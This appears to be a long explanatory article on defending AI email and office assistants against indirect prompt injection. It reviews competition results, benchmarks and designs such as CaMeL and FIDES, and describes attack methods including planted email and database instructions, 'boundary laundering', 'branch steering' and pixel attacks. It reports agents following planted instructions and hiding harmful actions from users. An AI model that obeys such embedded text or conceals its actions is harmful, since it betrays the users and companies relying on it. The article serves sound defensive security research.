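A company that wants to protect its assistant from malicious emails can scan incoming text and block whatever looks like an attack. It can also mark outside text so the model recognises it, or choose a model whose developer has trained it to ignore embedded instructions. Many products combine these methods. Microsoft, for example, uses both marking and a scanner called Prompt Shields, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*. All three methods make attacks less likely to succeed, but attackers may still find wording that works, and perhaps always will. The value of each method depends on how often it fails, how much legitimate mail it blocks and how much less useful it makes the assistant.

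### How the methods work

The simplest scanner is a text classifier, a small model trained on examples of malicious and harmless messages. It scores each new message, and the software blocks any message that scores above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but blocks more harmless messages. A classifier adds little cost or delay. However, it usually scores the message without access to the user's request, which makes it harder to distinguish malicious instructions from the many instructions in legitimate business email.

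A company can instead use a second language model to check whether a message contains an injection. This LLM judge handles unfamiliar wording better, but running a large model on every email costs much more.

TaskTracker, a research tool, records a model's internal activity after the model reads the user's request and again after it reads an email. A simple classifier then compares the two recordings to determine whether the model's task has changed. An email that only supplies information should leave the task mostly unchanged, while one that contains a command may change it. TaskTracker needs access to a model's internals, but not necessarily those of the model that answers the user, so a company could run it on an open model to protect an assistant built on a closed one.

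Marking lets every email through. In a version called spotlighting, the software encloses outside text in markers with a random ending that the sender can't predict, and replaces the spaces in the text with a short random string. The developer tells the model not to follow instructions in text marked this way. Spotlighting produces no false alarms, but the model may understand the altered text less well. The method also relies on the model following the developer's rule, which again depends on training.

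Developers train models to rank instructions by source, as in the instruction hierarchy, or to ignore embedded instructions altogether, as Meta did with SecAlign. Each SecAlign training example contains a user's request, a document with a planted instruction, and two possible answers, one that does what the user asked and one that follows the planted instruction. The developer adjusts the model to prefer the first answer.

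Trained resistance needs no extra software once the model is running, but it can make the model reject legitimate requests. A model that ignored every instruction in an email couldn't help an employee who wants it to change an order as a customer's email asks.

### An email competition with the defences switched on

*LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) tested scanners and marking in a public competition on a simulated email assistant. Contestants wrote emails to the assistant's user, who only asked the assistant to summarise recent mail or answer a question about a project. To win, an email had to reach the model's context, get past the defence and make the assistant send a specified message to a specified address. At the hardest of the four levels, the message had to contain a profit forecast from someone else's email.

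The contestants knew which defence they faced. After each attempt, they learned which steps had worked but never saw the assistant's answer. The assistant used either Phi-3-medium, an open model from Microsoft, or OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, which had instruction-hierarchy training. In the first phase, from December 2024 to February 2025, 292 teams made 370,724 submissions. The organisers then strengthened the defences and ran a second phase in March and April 2025, which drew another 90,916 submissions. In all, 839 people took part and wrote 208,095 different emails.

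Fewer than 1 percent of first-phase submissions succeeded. The assistant retrieved about 362,000 of them, and about 180,000 of those escaped detection. Of the undetected emails, 7,200 made the assistant call its email tool, and 3,000 of those made it call the tool with the right address and content. The emails that the defences caught triggered the tool 19 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for those that got through, so disguising an attack well enough to pass a filter seems to weaken it. The true difference is probably smaller, because contestants also sent some harmless emails to test the defences.

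The table compares the defences. The organisers measured detection by rerunning each detector on 25,323 first-phase emails that had triggered the tool, and measured false alarms on 1,000 real emails from Enron, a bankrupt energy company whose mail is public. The last column gives the share of teams that eventually beat each defence, among those that tried it at the hardest level with GPT-4o-mini.

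| Defence | Attacks caught | Honest emails flagged | Teams that beat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier (Prompt Shields) | 60.4% | 0% | 60.0% |
| Spotlighting | Not a detector | None | 52.9% |
| TaskTracker, using Phi-3 | 76.1% | 4.0% | 44.0% |
| LLM judge | 99.4% | 5.0% | 31.8% |
| All together | 99.8% | 10.0% | 16.6% |

The first two columns come from separate tests, possibly with different thresholds, so they are only roughly comparable, but the broad pattern is clear. The classifier raised no false alarms but missed two in five attacks. The judge missed almost no attacks, but an employee who gets a hundred emails a day could expect it to flag five legitimate ones. With every defence running, it would be ten a day.

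The classifier's poor result is credible because Microsoft makes the classifier and employed most of the organisers. The classifier did even worse in the second phase, catching 42.5 percent of attacks, while an updated version caught 48.7 percent. In EchoLeak, an email written like ordinary business mail had already got past Copilot's classifier. TaskTracker improved with newer models. Using Phi-4, it caught 88.1 percent of the first-phase attacks and 99.8 percent of the later ones, and wrongly flagged 5.7 percent of the Enron emails.

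With spotlighting, almost no attack on Phi-3 succeeded when the context held ten emails. Abdelnabi and colleagues suspect that the model could not process the complicated format, which would mean the attacks failed because it could no longer read the emails. GPT-4o-mini could still perform its task with the marked text, so its results are a fairer test. On that model, spotlighting was only slightly harder to beat than the classifier.

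Teams that beat the classifier needed an average of 89 submissions for their first success. The average was 159 for TaskTracker and 506 for the judge. These averages leave out teams that never succeeded, so they understate the work involved. An outsider who emails a real company also gets no report on which steps worked. But an attacker with their own subscription to the same assistant could practise on it and use software to make hundreds of attempts.

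The best result came in the second phase, when nobody beat the full set of defences with GPT-4o-mini. By then the organisers had updated the classifier and TaskTracker, rewritten the judge's instructions, added new rules for the assistant and removed special tokens from incoming text. They had also added a blocklist of first-phase attacks. To catch rewordings as well, its software paraphrased each sentence in a known attack, measured the distance between the embeddings of the paraphrases and the original, and used the distances to set a separate limit for each sentence. Since the organisers made all these changes at once, readers can't tell from the result which mattered most. The second phase also had fewer contestants and left out the two hardest levels.

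Attacks on GPT-4o-mini succeeded least often at the first level, where the context held only two emails. Instruction-hierarchy training may become less effective as the context grows, but the attacker's email was also in a different position at that level, which could explain the result instead. If context length is the cause, the problem would be worse for office assistants that read far more than ten emails at a time.

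### False alarms: a worked illustration

Suppose a filter catches 99 percent of malicious emails and wrongly flags 1 percent of honest ones. A company receives 10,000 emails, of which 10 are malicious. On average the filter flags

0.99 × 10 = 9.9 malicious emails and 0.01 × 9,990 = 99.9 honest ones.

The share of alerts that are right is

9.9 / (9.9 + 99.9) ≈ 0.09, or 9 percent.

If a filter correctly classifies 99 percent of both malicious and honest emails, and one email in 1,000 is malicious, about ten of every eleven alerts will be false because attacks are so rare. If only one email in 100,000 were malicious, about one alert in a thousand would be correct.

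The rates measured in the competition are less favourable than these invented ones. With the same 10 malicious emails in 10,000, about 2 percent of the LLM judge's alerts would be correct, and about 1 percent of the alerts from all the defences together. The text classifier looks much better because it flagged none of the 1,000 Enron emails, but a detector that wrongly flags 0.3 percent of legitimate emails would have about a one in twenty chance of doing the same. At that rate, five out of six of its alerts would be false.

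How much false alarms matter depends on what happens after an alert. If the software quarantines the email, the furniture maker may lose an order. If a member of staff has to review each alert, that person will soon stop expecting to find anything. A less disruptive response is to leave the email in the inbox but keep it out of the assistant's context. A false alarm then means only that the employee's summary is missing one item, and the judge's 5 percent may be tolerable.

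### Thirteen models without filters

Another public competition tested the models' own resistance. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) published the results in March in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*. The security company Gray Swan AI ran the competition with several AI developers and the British and American governments' AI institutes, and asked vendors to turn off any filters around their models. Over three weeks, 464 participants competed for $40,000 in prizes, making about 272,000 attack attempts on 13 models in 41 scenarios. Of these, 8,648 succeeded, or about 3.2 percent.

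In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent email. The attacker controls a marketing email in the inbox and tries to make the assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the model both took the harmful action and hid it from the user.

Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates ranging from 0.5 percent of 12,000 attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent of 19,600 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The rate was 1.0 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 1.3 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 4.8 percent for Kimi K2, a Chinese model with public parameters. Like the Claude models, the GPT-5 models did clearly better than most. Anthropic, which makes Claude, had proposed the competition, but the participants did not know which model they were attacking.

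A model's general ability was a poor predictor of its resistance to attack. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored about 85 percent on a hard science test, yet attacks on Gemini succeeded nearly twice as often as attacks on Kimi. Across all the models, the correlation between science score and attack success rate was −0.31, which could easily be due to chance with so few models. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that how a developer trains a model matters more, which suggests that developers can deliberately improve resistance.

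Although attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded only 0.5 percent of the time, participants still beat it in 13 of 37 scenarios. Successes against every model kept accumulating at a fairly steady pace, with no sign that participants were running out of ideas. The 0.5 percent rate is also lower because an attack counted only if the assistant hid the harmful action. When Opus 4.5 took the harmful action, it met the other requirements in only 24 percent of cases, so it followed the attacker's orders about four times as often as the rate suggests. The uncounted cases matter because some actions, such as paying a stranger, do about as much harm whether or not the assistant mentions them afterwards.

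However, participants had more information than most attackers do. They saw the whole conversation up to that point and knew exactly which action to aim for. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their rates an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are in a single turn. That seems too strong, because the rates average over every attempt, including beginners' experiments. A skilled attacker with a finished attack does much better. When the organisers reran successful attacks against the same Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again.

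The organisers also tested whether attacks transfer between models by running 2,679 successful attacks on all 13 models and two others. The attacks worked 2.5 percent of the time on Claude Opus 4.5, 16 percent on Gemini 3 Pro, 45 percent on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 53 percent on Qwen3 VL, another open Chinese model. These rates are higher than in the competition because every attack in the set had already succeeded against at least one model. Gemini 3 Pro was one of the two added models, so nobody had yet adapted attacks to it.

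Attacks transferred mostly from more resistant models to less resistant ones. The 44 attacks in the set that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked on the other models between 44 and 81 percent of the time, while none of those that had beaten Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. An attacker who doesn't know which model a company uses would therefore do best to develop attacks against the most resistant one. One participant's 63 nearly identical attacks together succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. This suggests that models from different companies share weaknesses, perhaps because they learn to follow instructions in similar ways.

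Attacks succeeded most often against agents that use tools, such as email assistants, at a rate of 4.8 percent, compared with 3.1 percent for agents that operate a computer through its screen and 2.5 percent for programming agents. The programming scenarios used records of real sessions, which may have resembled the models' safety training more closely.

### Repeated attempts: a worked illustration

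An attacker whose email fails can send another. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

With a success rate of 0.5 percent and 200 attempts, this gives

1 − 0.995^200 ≈ 0.63, or 63 percent.

Real attempts are rarely independent, because they face the same model and filter and often share wording. If a filter recognises one phrase, it will stop every email that contains it. An average success rate can also hide large differences between attacks. If one email in 200 always works and the other 199 never do, the average is 0.5 percent, but resending one of the 199 never works. These effects make repetition less useful than the formula predicts. But an attacker who learns from each failure can do better than the formula, because *p* rises with each attempt.

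The table compares published results for Claude models. The first two rows come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* and concern especially strong attacks in a Gray Swan test. The next two rows come from CoderLegion's *Hardening the Agentic Perimeter*, and the last row comes from VentureBeat. The last column gives the result of applying the formula to the rate for one attempt.

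| Model and setting | One attempt | Repeated attempts | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, strong attacks | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10 | 38% |
| Opus 4.5, strong attacks | 4.7% | 63.0% after 100 | 99% |
| Opus 4.5, programming | 0.7% | 17.5% after 200 | 75% |
| Opus 4.5, programming with extended thinking | 0.3% | 10.0% after 200 | 45% |
| Opus 4.6, operating a screen with extended thinking | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | Nearly 100% |

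The formula's estimate is close for ten attempts but far too high for 200. Even so, the success rate for one attempt greatly understates what a persistent attacker can achieve. In the programming tests, attacks on Opus 4.5 were at least 25 times as likely to succeed with 200 attempts as with one.

The last three rows describe models without additional safeguards. When Anthropic tested Opus 4.6 on screens with safeguards on, the rate after 200 attempts fell from 78.6 to 57.1 percent. In a restricted programming environment, the same model withstood all 200 attempts without safeguards. A company therefore can't infer much about how a model will handle a screen from its programming results alone.

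If an attacker sends one email to 10,000 people whose assistants read it, and it has a 0.5 percent chance of working on each assistant, it will work on 50 of them on average, whether or not the outcomes are independent. When the outcomes are strongly linked, the email tends to work on a great many assistants or on none.

### The newest models

Resistance has kept improving. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, and The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports an attack success rate of 2.0 percent in a Gray Swan test that allowed 15 attempts, down from 5.5 percent for Opus 4.8. For agents that use a browser in Anthropic's own software, no attack succeeded in any of 129 scenarios.

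These are very good results, and an attacker with one crude email would almost certainly fail. But even if the 129 scenarios were a random sample of what attackers will try, seeing no successful attacks would be consistent with a true success rate of up to about 2.3 percent. The scenarios also can't include attacks that nobody has thought of yet. Part of the progress on Gray Swan's tests may come from familiarity, since the company gave the developers in its competition the attacks that had beaten their own models.

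In October 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99 percent of direct injections and 97.13 percent of indirect ones (Cross, 2026, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*). About one direct attack in 10,000 succeeded, and about one indirect attack in 35. The indirect rate is the relevant one for an assistant that reads strangers' mail. It is not comparable with the 2.0 percent for Opus 5, because the two tests used different attacks and one measured success after 15 attempts, the other after a single attempt.

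The main evidence on Google's latest generation of models comes from PromptArmor, a security vendor with a commercial interest in the findings. Its benchmark, *FrontierBreach*, tests agents on long office tasks, such as analysing a portfolio of bonds. PromptArmor describes it as the only known benchmark to record a successful attack on Gemini 4 Carbon. If that is right, the older benchmarks have become too easy to show how the newest models fail.

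### Fixed tests and attackers who adapt

A defence can score well on a benchmark because it has learned the benchmark's attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), by Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, examined twelve published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks, most with reported attack success rates near zero. The researchers adapted their attacks to each defence and got past most of them more than 90 percent of the time. The original figures were accurate for the attacks tested, but they are weak evidence of how well a defence resists an attacker who knows how it works and keeps trying.

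Many benchmarks contain few distinct attacks. WASP, a test for browser agents, has 84 cases built from two templates. On AgentDojo, even a simple classifier cut the attack success rate to 8 percent. Models can look strong on such tests, so Abdelnabi and colleagues replayed the emails from their competition on models that had not taken part. SecAlign had kept attacks below 5 percent on earlier benchmarks, but 32 percent of the replayed emails worked on it. For GPT-5, the success rate was at most 0.2 percent on earlier tests of agents but 22.8 percent on the replayed emails, even at its highest reasoning setting. For GPT-5 mini, 47 percent of the emails worked.

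Nobody had revised these emails for the new models, so a determined attacker could probably have succeeded even more often. The emails also worked outside the setting they were written for. When the researchers gave them to GPT-4o as a data file for a programming agent to analyse, 37 percent succeeded, compared with 58 percent in the email assistant.

Writing new attacks no longer takes hundreds of people. The same researchers had GPT-5.4 sort the successful emails into twelve broad types and write 500 new ones. Of these, 90 worked on GPT-5.4-mini and 10 on GPT-5.2. The 2 percent rate for GPT-5.2 is only partly reassuring, because GPT-5.4 got no feedback and no second try.

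A case from August 2026 shows that a system can pass a fixed test and still be vulnerable to an attack designed for it. Anthropic had commissioned an outside firm to test an automatic safety check in its programming agent, Claude Code. The firm ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and no attack succeeded. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) reports that Johann Rehberger then designed an attack specifically for the system, which worked roughly 60 to 80 percent of the time in a small sample.

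Both results can be correct. With 720 runs and no failures, the success rate of the attacks in the test is very probably below half a percent. Repeating the same 72 scenarios makes that estimate more precise, but it can't reveal an attack that they don't include. Gray Swan plans to repeat its competition every quarter, with new scenarios and the latest models.

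## Keeping untrusted content away from decisions

Filtering emails and training the model to resist attacks lower the chance that an email fools it. Other designs are built on the assumption that one eventually will, and use ordinary software to limit what can happen next.

### One model to plan and another to read

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed dividing an assistant between two language models. The privileged model receives the user's request and can call tools, but it never reads untrusted content. The quarantined model reads untrusted content but has no tools.

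Suppose a user asks the assistant to update a to-do list from Julia's latest email. The privileged model directs the software to fetch the email, pass it to the quarantined model to extract the tasks, and add the result to the list. It refers to the email and the tasks by variable names, without seeing their contents. If the email includes an instruction to delete the mailbox, only the quarantined model reads it, and that model can't delete anything. The instruction could still put a false task on the list.

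Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, distinguish control-flow integrity from data-flow security. Control-flow integrity means the planner alone determines which tool calls can run, in what order and under what conditions. Data-flow security means untrusted content can't manipulate the values those calls use. The two-model pattern provides control-flow integrity but not data-flow security.

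### CaMeL and the address in Ana's email

Google DeepMind's CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues described in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), adds protection for the values. Willison credits it with addressing a flaw in his own pattern. As Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) explain in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, it works in four steps:

1. The privileged model turns the user's request into a short program. It sees the request and descriptions of the tools, but no emails or files.
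2. When the program needs something from untrusted text, such as a date, it calls the quarantined model. The answer becomes a value in the program, which the privileged model doesn't see.
3. An interpreter, the software that runs the program, tracks where each value came from and who may read it. A value made from several others inherits their restrictions.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the values against a security policy and refuses any call that breaks it.

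Suppose an employee of the furniture maker says, "Send the notes to the address in Ana's email." The program finds Ana's email, has the quarantined model extract an address, opens the notes and sends them. The interpreter might label the values as follows.

| Value | Origin | Trusted? | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's email | The mailbox | No | Ana and the employee |
| The address | The quarantined model's reading of that email | No | Ana and the employee |
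| The notes | A company folder | Yes | The employee's team |

A sensible policy for the final step is to send the notes only to people who are already allowed to read them. If Ana is on the team and the address is hers, the interpreter sends the email. Otherwise it blocks the call or asks the employee.

The privileged model wrote the plan before anything opened the mailbox, so Ana's email cannot change the plan, for example by adding a step that forwards other messages. The address can still be wrong. A stranger may have forged the email, or a sentence in it may cause the quarantined model to return a different address. The program would then do what the employee asked but with the wrong recipient, and only the policy could stop it.

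The same policy would block an honest request if Ana had given the address of a new customer who is not on the list of readers. The interpreter can't tell the two cases apart, as in the theorem of Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, so it needs more evidence or a decision from the employee.

### FIDES and labels that combine

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system. Like CaMeL, it uses information-flow control to restrict where labelled data may go. CaMeL's planner writes the whole program in advance, while the FIDES planner chooses one tool call at a time and can read trusted results before choosing the next.

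When a tool returns untrusted content, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. The planner may open the variable, but FIDES then treats the planner's later decisions as influenced by untrusted content.

FIDES uses two kinds of label. A confidentiality label can list the people who may read a piece of data, and combining two pieces leaves only the people on both lists. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives the example of Alex, who asks an assistant to answer his email. Priya has sent him a preview of the quarterly sales, and Marco, who isn't authorised to see the figures yet, has also written. A reply based on both emails has the readers

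{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex},

so the assistant can't send it to Marco on its own. The rule prevents this leak even though nobody has attacked the assistant.

An integrity label can list everyone who might have written the data. These lists add together, so one untrusted source makes the result untrusted.

Costa and colleagues give two basic policies. A consequential tool call may run only if everything that led to it was trusted, and data may go only to people allowed to read it. A developer can relax the first rule for particular values. For example, the recipient of a message might have to come from a trusted source, while its text may draw on a web search. The relaxed rule would still block the request about Ana, because the address comes from her email.

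FIDES can also account for how much information an untrusted answer could carry. Suppose a user wants the assistant to check three emails for a meeting request and create a calendar event if it finds one. The planner sends the quarantined model a yes-or-no question and reads only the answer. A malicious email can then affect the plan only through that one-bit answer, which determines whether the assistant creates an event. The details of the event still come from the email and may be false.

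### Patterns for narrower assistants

In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025), Beurer-Kellner and colleagues say they think general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable security guarantees with current language models. They propose several designs for agents with limited jobs. In each design, once an agent has read untrusted input, that input cannot trigger a consequential action.

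The two-model pattern is one of these designs. Willison summarises another, map-reduce, with the example of an agent that finds the month's invoices and sends them to the accounting department. A separate model reads each file and can report only whether it is relevant. Software then sends the files marked relevant. A malicious file can be wrongly marked relevant, so accounting may still receive a false invoice, but the file can't change the recipient or how other files are marked.

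| Design | What it guarantees | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | Only planned tool calls run, with values the policy allows | A task the model can plan in advance, suitable policies, and a correct interpreter |
| FIDES | Tool calls follow the policy, and private data does not flow directly to people who may not read it | Correct labels on every source of data, and suitable policies |
| Design patterns | Untrusted input cannot trigger a consequential action | A job narrow enough for the developer to restrict in advance |

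### Results on AgentDojo

The usual benchmark for these systems is *AgentDojo* (2024), which was introduced with 97 user tasks and 629 security tests. The tasks take place in four simulated settings: an office workspace, a bank, a travel service and the chat program Slack. Each security test combines a user's task, such as summarising unread emails, with an attacker's goal, such as sending calendar events to an outside server.

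*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) explains that the malicious text appears where an outsider's text naturally would, for example in the body of an email. Fixed code then inspects the simulated mailbox or bank account to see whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it carried out the attacker's goal. This avoids relying on another model as a judge. In the version that Peters-Gill and colleagues adapted, pairing every user task with every attack goal in the same setting gives

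40 × 14 + 16 × 9 + 21 × 5 + 20 × 7 = 949 tests,

for the workspace, bank, Slack and travel settings in that order.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o. The table shows how many attacks succeeded, excluding those they considered misjudged, and the share of user tasks completed when there was no attack.

| System | Successful attacks | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
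| Ordinary agent | 152 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent with policy checks | 0 | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES without policy checks | 21 | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% |
| FIDES with policy checks | 0 | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

The policy checks stopped every attack with either planner. FIDES's advantage is that hiding untrusted text lets the planner do more afterwards. With the checks on, FIDES completed an average of 50 percent of tasks across the four settings, compared with 42 percent for the ordinary agent. The unprotected agent completed 84 percent. This gap was smaller with OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, which raised FIDES's score in the travel setting from 41 to 68 percent.

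The zeros also depend on how the researchers chose the labels. They marked a type of field as untrusted if any AgentDojo attack used it. A company can't know in advance which fields its attackers will use, so the result shows that the checks work with correct labels but doesn't show that developers will choose them correctly.

*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports a rerun of the banking tests on CaMeL. With the policies on, CaMeL blocked the attack in every completed run but finished the user's task in 18 of 48 attempts, about half as many as with the policies off.

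They also worked out which part of the design stops which attacks. In 97 of the 144 banking tests, the attacker needs a tool that the user's task would never involve, such as a payment when the user only wants a summary of recent transactions. Fixing the plan in advance is generally enough to stop these attacks. In the other 47, the plan already contains a step the attacker could misuse, so the result depends on the policy.

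AgentDojo's attacks no longer test the best models well. Peters-Gill and colleagues used a version adapted for several cooperating agents and found that attacks succeeded 36.1 percent of the time against an undefended GPT-4.1, 1.5 percent against Claude Fable 5 and never against GPT-5.5. They warn that GPT-5.5's result may reflect the benchmark's attacks rather than general resistance. This limitation matters less for CaMeL and FIDES than for a filter, because the main argument for them is how they restrict tool calls. The benchmark is more useful for measuring how many tasks the two systems can still complete.

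### When the document contains the next step

Costa and colleagues classify 20 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks as data-dependent, meaning that the right sequence of tool calls or the right reply depends on what the agent reads. Sixteen of these are in the banking and Slack settings, where the policies reduce performance the most. Xiang and colleagues count only six tasks that require a change of plan or policy. The two counts are probably compatible, since a program with prepared branches can handle many of the other data-dependent tasks.

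The hardest requests are those that require the assistant to do whatever a document says. In one banking task, the assistant must read a file and follow its instructions precisely. When Garby and colleagues ran this task without policies, CaMeL's planner wrote a fixed program that could call any available tool if the file contained an instruction to do so. Two attacks then succeeded even though they needed tools that the program should not have included.

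Garby and colleagues built an agent called Randori, whose planner can mark an untrusted value as acceptable for a particular use. They call this endorsement. The planner must decide whether to endorse a value before reading it, and the program records the decision where a reviewer can find it. Randori completed about twice as many banking tasks as CaMeL did with its policies on, and attacks succeeded in two of 1,296 runs.

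In both of those runs, the user had asked the agent to pay according to a text file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a false payment request. Without endorsement, the attack failed, but the agent couldn't do the legitimate task either. The same case came up in the original CaMeL tests. A label can mark the file as untrusted, but the user has still asked the agent to rely on it.

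Peters-Gill and colleagues found that most of CaMeL's failures on ordinary tasks came from committing to a plan too early. Sometimes an agent couldn't find data for the requested machine or dates and returned data for similar ones, and the program continued without detecting the mismatch. On AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks, CaMeL lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models. For the two strongest, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the average loss was 13.4 points. Better planners seem to reduce this loss but have not eliminated it.

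### Agents that give each other instructions

CaMeL's guarantee can fail when several protected agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system with a coordinator, an agent that searched a database and an agent that sent messages. Each ran CaMeL with no security policies. The user asked the system to summarize job applicants and send the summary to a colleague, Julie, on Slack, but the database contained a planted instruction to also send the information to an outside address.

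The database agent and the coordinator both handled the planted text as data. The coordinator then included the summary in its request to the messaging agent, which treats the coordinator as its user. The messaging agent's planner therefore read the planted instruction as part of a trusted request and added an email to the outside address. Each agent followed its own plan, but the text went from untrusted to trusted as it passed between them, which the researchers call "boundary laundering".

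Their repair, multi-CaMeL, gives agents separate channels for instructions and data. The interpreter keeps all tool output out of the instruction channel, and data keeps its labels when it moves between agents. Across five models, the average attack success rate was 12.9 percent without protection, 0.2 percent with CaMeL on each agent and zero with multi-CaMeL. On AssetOpsBench, the repair lowered task success by another 3.2 points on average. It covers agents arranged in a hierarchy, so it does not yet apply to agents that message one another freely, like the OpenClaw agents in group chats.

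### Plans for a screen the planner cannot see

This approach is harder to apply to an agent that works through a computer's screen, because its planner can't know in advance where a button will be or whether a pop-up will appear. Foerster and colleagues had the planner write a program with many branches. The program queries a quarantined model that can see the screen, for example about whether a cookie notice is visible and where its button is, and then takes the branch the planner wrote for that answer. These programs averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about five tool calls and four branches for CaMeL on AgentDojo.

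The researchers tested this design on OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks, and report that it keeps up to 57 percent of a leading model's performance. Of 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could do without the protection, the protected system completed 62 within five attempts, which gives the 57 percent figure, but only 31, or 28 percent, on the first attempt. The first-attempt figure is a better guide to ordinary use, because a failed attempt may already have changed a file or sent a message.

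The CaMeL version processed 1.88 times as many tokens as an unprotected agent. A FIDES version processed 29.6 times as many, because it resent the full history to the planner at every step.

Foerster and colleagues also showed how an attacker can exploit a fixed plan. They placed a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement. The plan already had a step for dismissing cookie notices, so when the quarantined model located the fake one, the agent clicked it and went to the attacker's website. The researchers call this "branch steering" because the attacker chooses among branches that the planner wrote. In a second attack, they altered the pixels of an advertisement so that the model returned the wrong position to click.

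CaMeL's usual policies are little help with clicks, because a click at a certain position may log in, buy something or delete a file, whereas a call to send an email has a clear meaning. The researchers tried comparing the screenshot with the page's code, and having a second model check the first. The code comparison caught the fake notice in one kind of advertisement but not another. It was hard to make the second model distinguish fake notices from real ones without also blocking useful actions, and the pixel attack got past both checks.

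It may be better to apply the policy to the web request that a click produces, because a request to post a comment means the same thing wherever the button was on the screen. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called ceLLMate that does this. Its rules depend on information from each website's developers, and predicting the right rules from what a user asks for is still an open problem.

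### False answers, indirect leaks and faulty enforcement

These designs protect the assistant's actions much better than the accuracy of what the user reads. Costa and colleagues treat a reply to the user as inconsequential, so their policies don't check it. They note that an email could make the quarantined model produce an empty summary. An email could presumably also make the model produce a false summary, as the invoice email that Barracuda described tried to do, and every tool call would still comply with the policy.

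Information can also leak without being copied. If an assistant emails a timber supplier only when stock is low, the supplier learns something about the stock just from receiving an email. FIDES does not prevent this kind of leak, and its guarantee does not cover clues such as timing. Costa and colleagues considered a stronger guarantee but rejected it as too restrictive, because it would essentially forbid the agent from taking any publicly visible action after reading something private.

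CaMeL tries to track some of these indirect flows, but Garby and colleagues found gaps in its software. When a secret determines whether a line runs, CaMeL labels the values that the line changes. If the program skips the line, CaMeL labels nothing, although the unchanged values also reveal the secret. CaMeL also retries after some failures, and the retry code is outside the part that tracks labels. Each attempt can reveal one bit, namely whether the policy blocked it, and repeated attempts can reveal an entire secret.

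A stranger would have difficulty exploiting either gap by email, because the planner writes the program without reading the email. But both gaps are failures of the component that is supposed to work when the models fail. Garby and colleagues built Randori on LLMbda, a small programming language for agents, and used the proof checker Lean to prove that the language's interpreter enforces the label rules. The proof fully covers programs without endorsement and limits what endorsement can weaken. Developers must still label the data correctly and put the checks in the right tools.

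### Writing the rules, or learning them

An agent's policy may have to change during a conversation. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to comment on an issue on GitLab, a site for software projects. The narrowest policy would only let the agent open that issue and write in its comment box. If the user then asks for a summary of the same issue, the agent needs different permissions, but its context may already contain untrusted text that could influence the new policy.

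Microsoft is trying to make this work manageable for developers. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced in May that FIDES was available as an experimental part of its Agent Framework. GitHub's command-line assistant, Copilot CLI, also has an experimental version of FIDES that enforces policies for selected GitHub tools if the user turns it on. For other services, Microsoft offers a gateway that adds labels. Each tool needs a description of its output, a function that passes labels from input to output, and a policy, though developers can choose a built-in policy.

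The Agent Framework treats any unlabeled tool as trusted and public, so a developer who forgets a label may not notice the mistake. The framework can also be too cautious, because by default one untrusted item in the context makes the rest of the run untrusted. If every blocked action triggers an approval prompt, an assistant that reads outside mail all day may interrupt its user so often that the user stops reading the prompts.

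Google has built a related idea into Chrome, though with weaker separation. The main planner still reads web pages, but a second model, the User Alignment Critic, sees a description of each proposed action without the page's content and rejects actions that don't serve the user's goal (Parker, 2025, *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*). A web page can't address the critic directly, but a misled planner might still propose an action that looks reasonable from its description alone. Google Cloud says CaMeL partly inspired the critic, which it describes as part of Chrome's auto browse feature. Chrome also limits which sites the agent may use for a task. The full design separates sites the agent may read from sites where it may also act, but the first version included only the list of sites where it may do both.

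Agent-Sentry (Sequeira, Damianakis and colleagues, *AGENT-SENTRY*, 2026) learns its rules from records of earlier runs. It tracks the order of tool calls and whether each value came from the user or from retrieved content. It then allows patterns seen only in legitimate runs and blocks those seen only in attacks. For anything else, a model that doesn't see the retrieved content judges whether the action fits the user's request.

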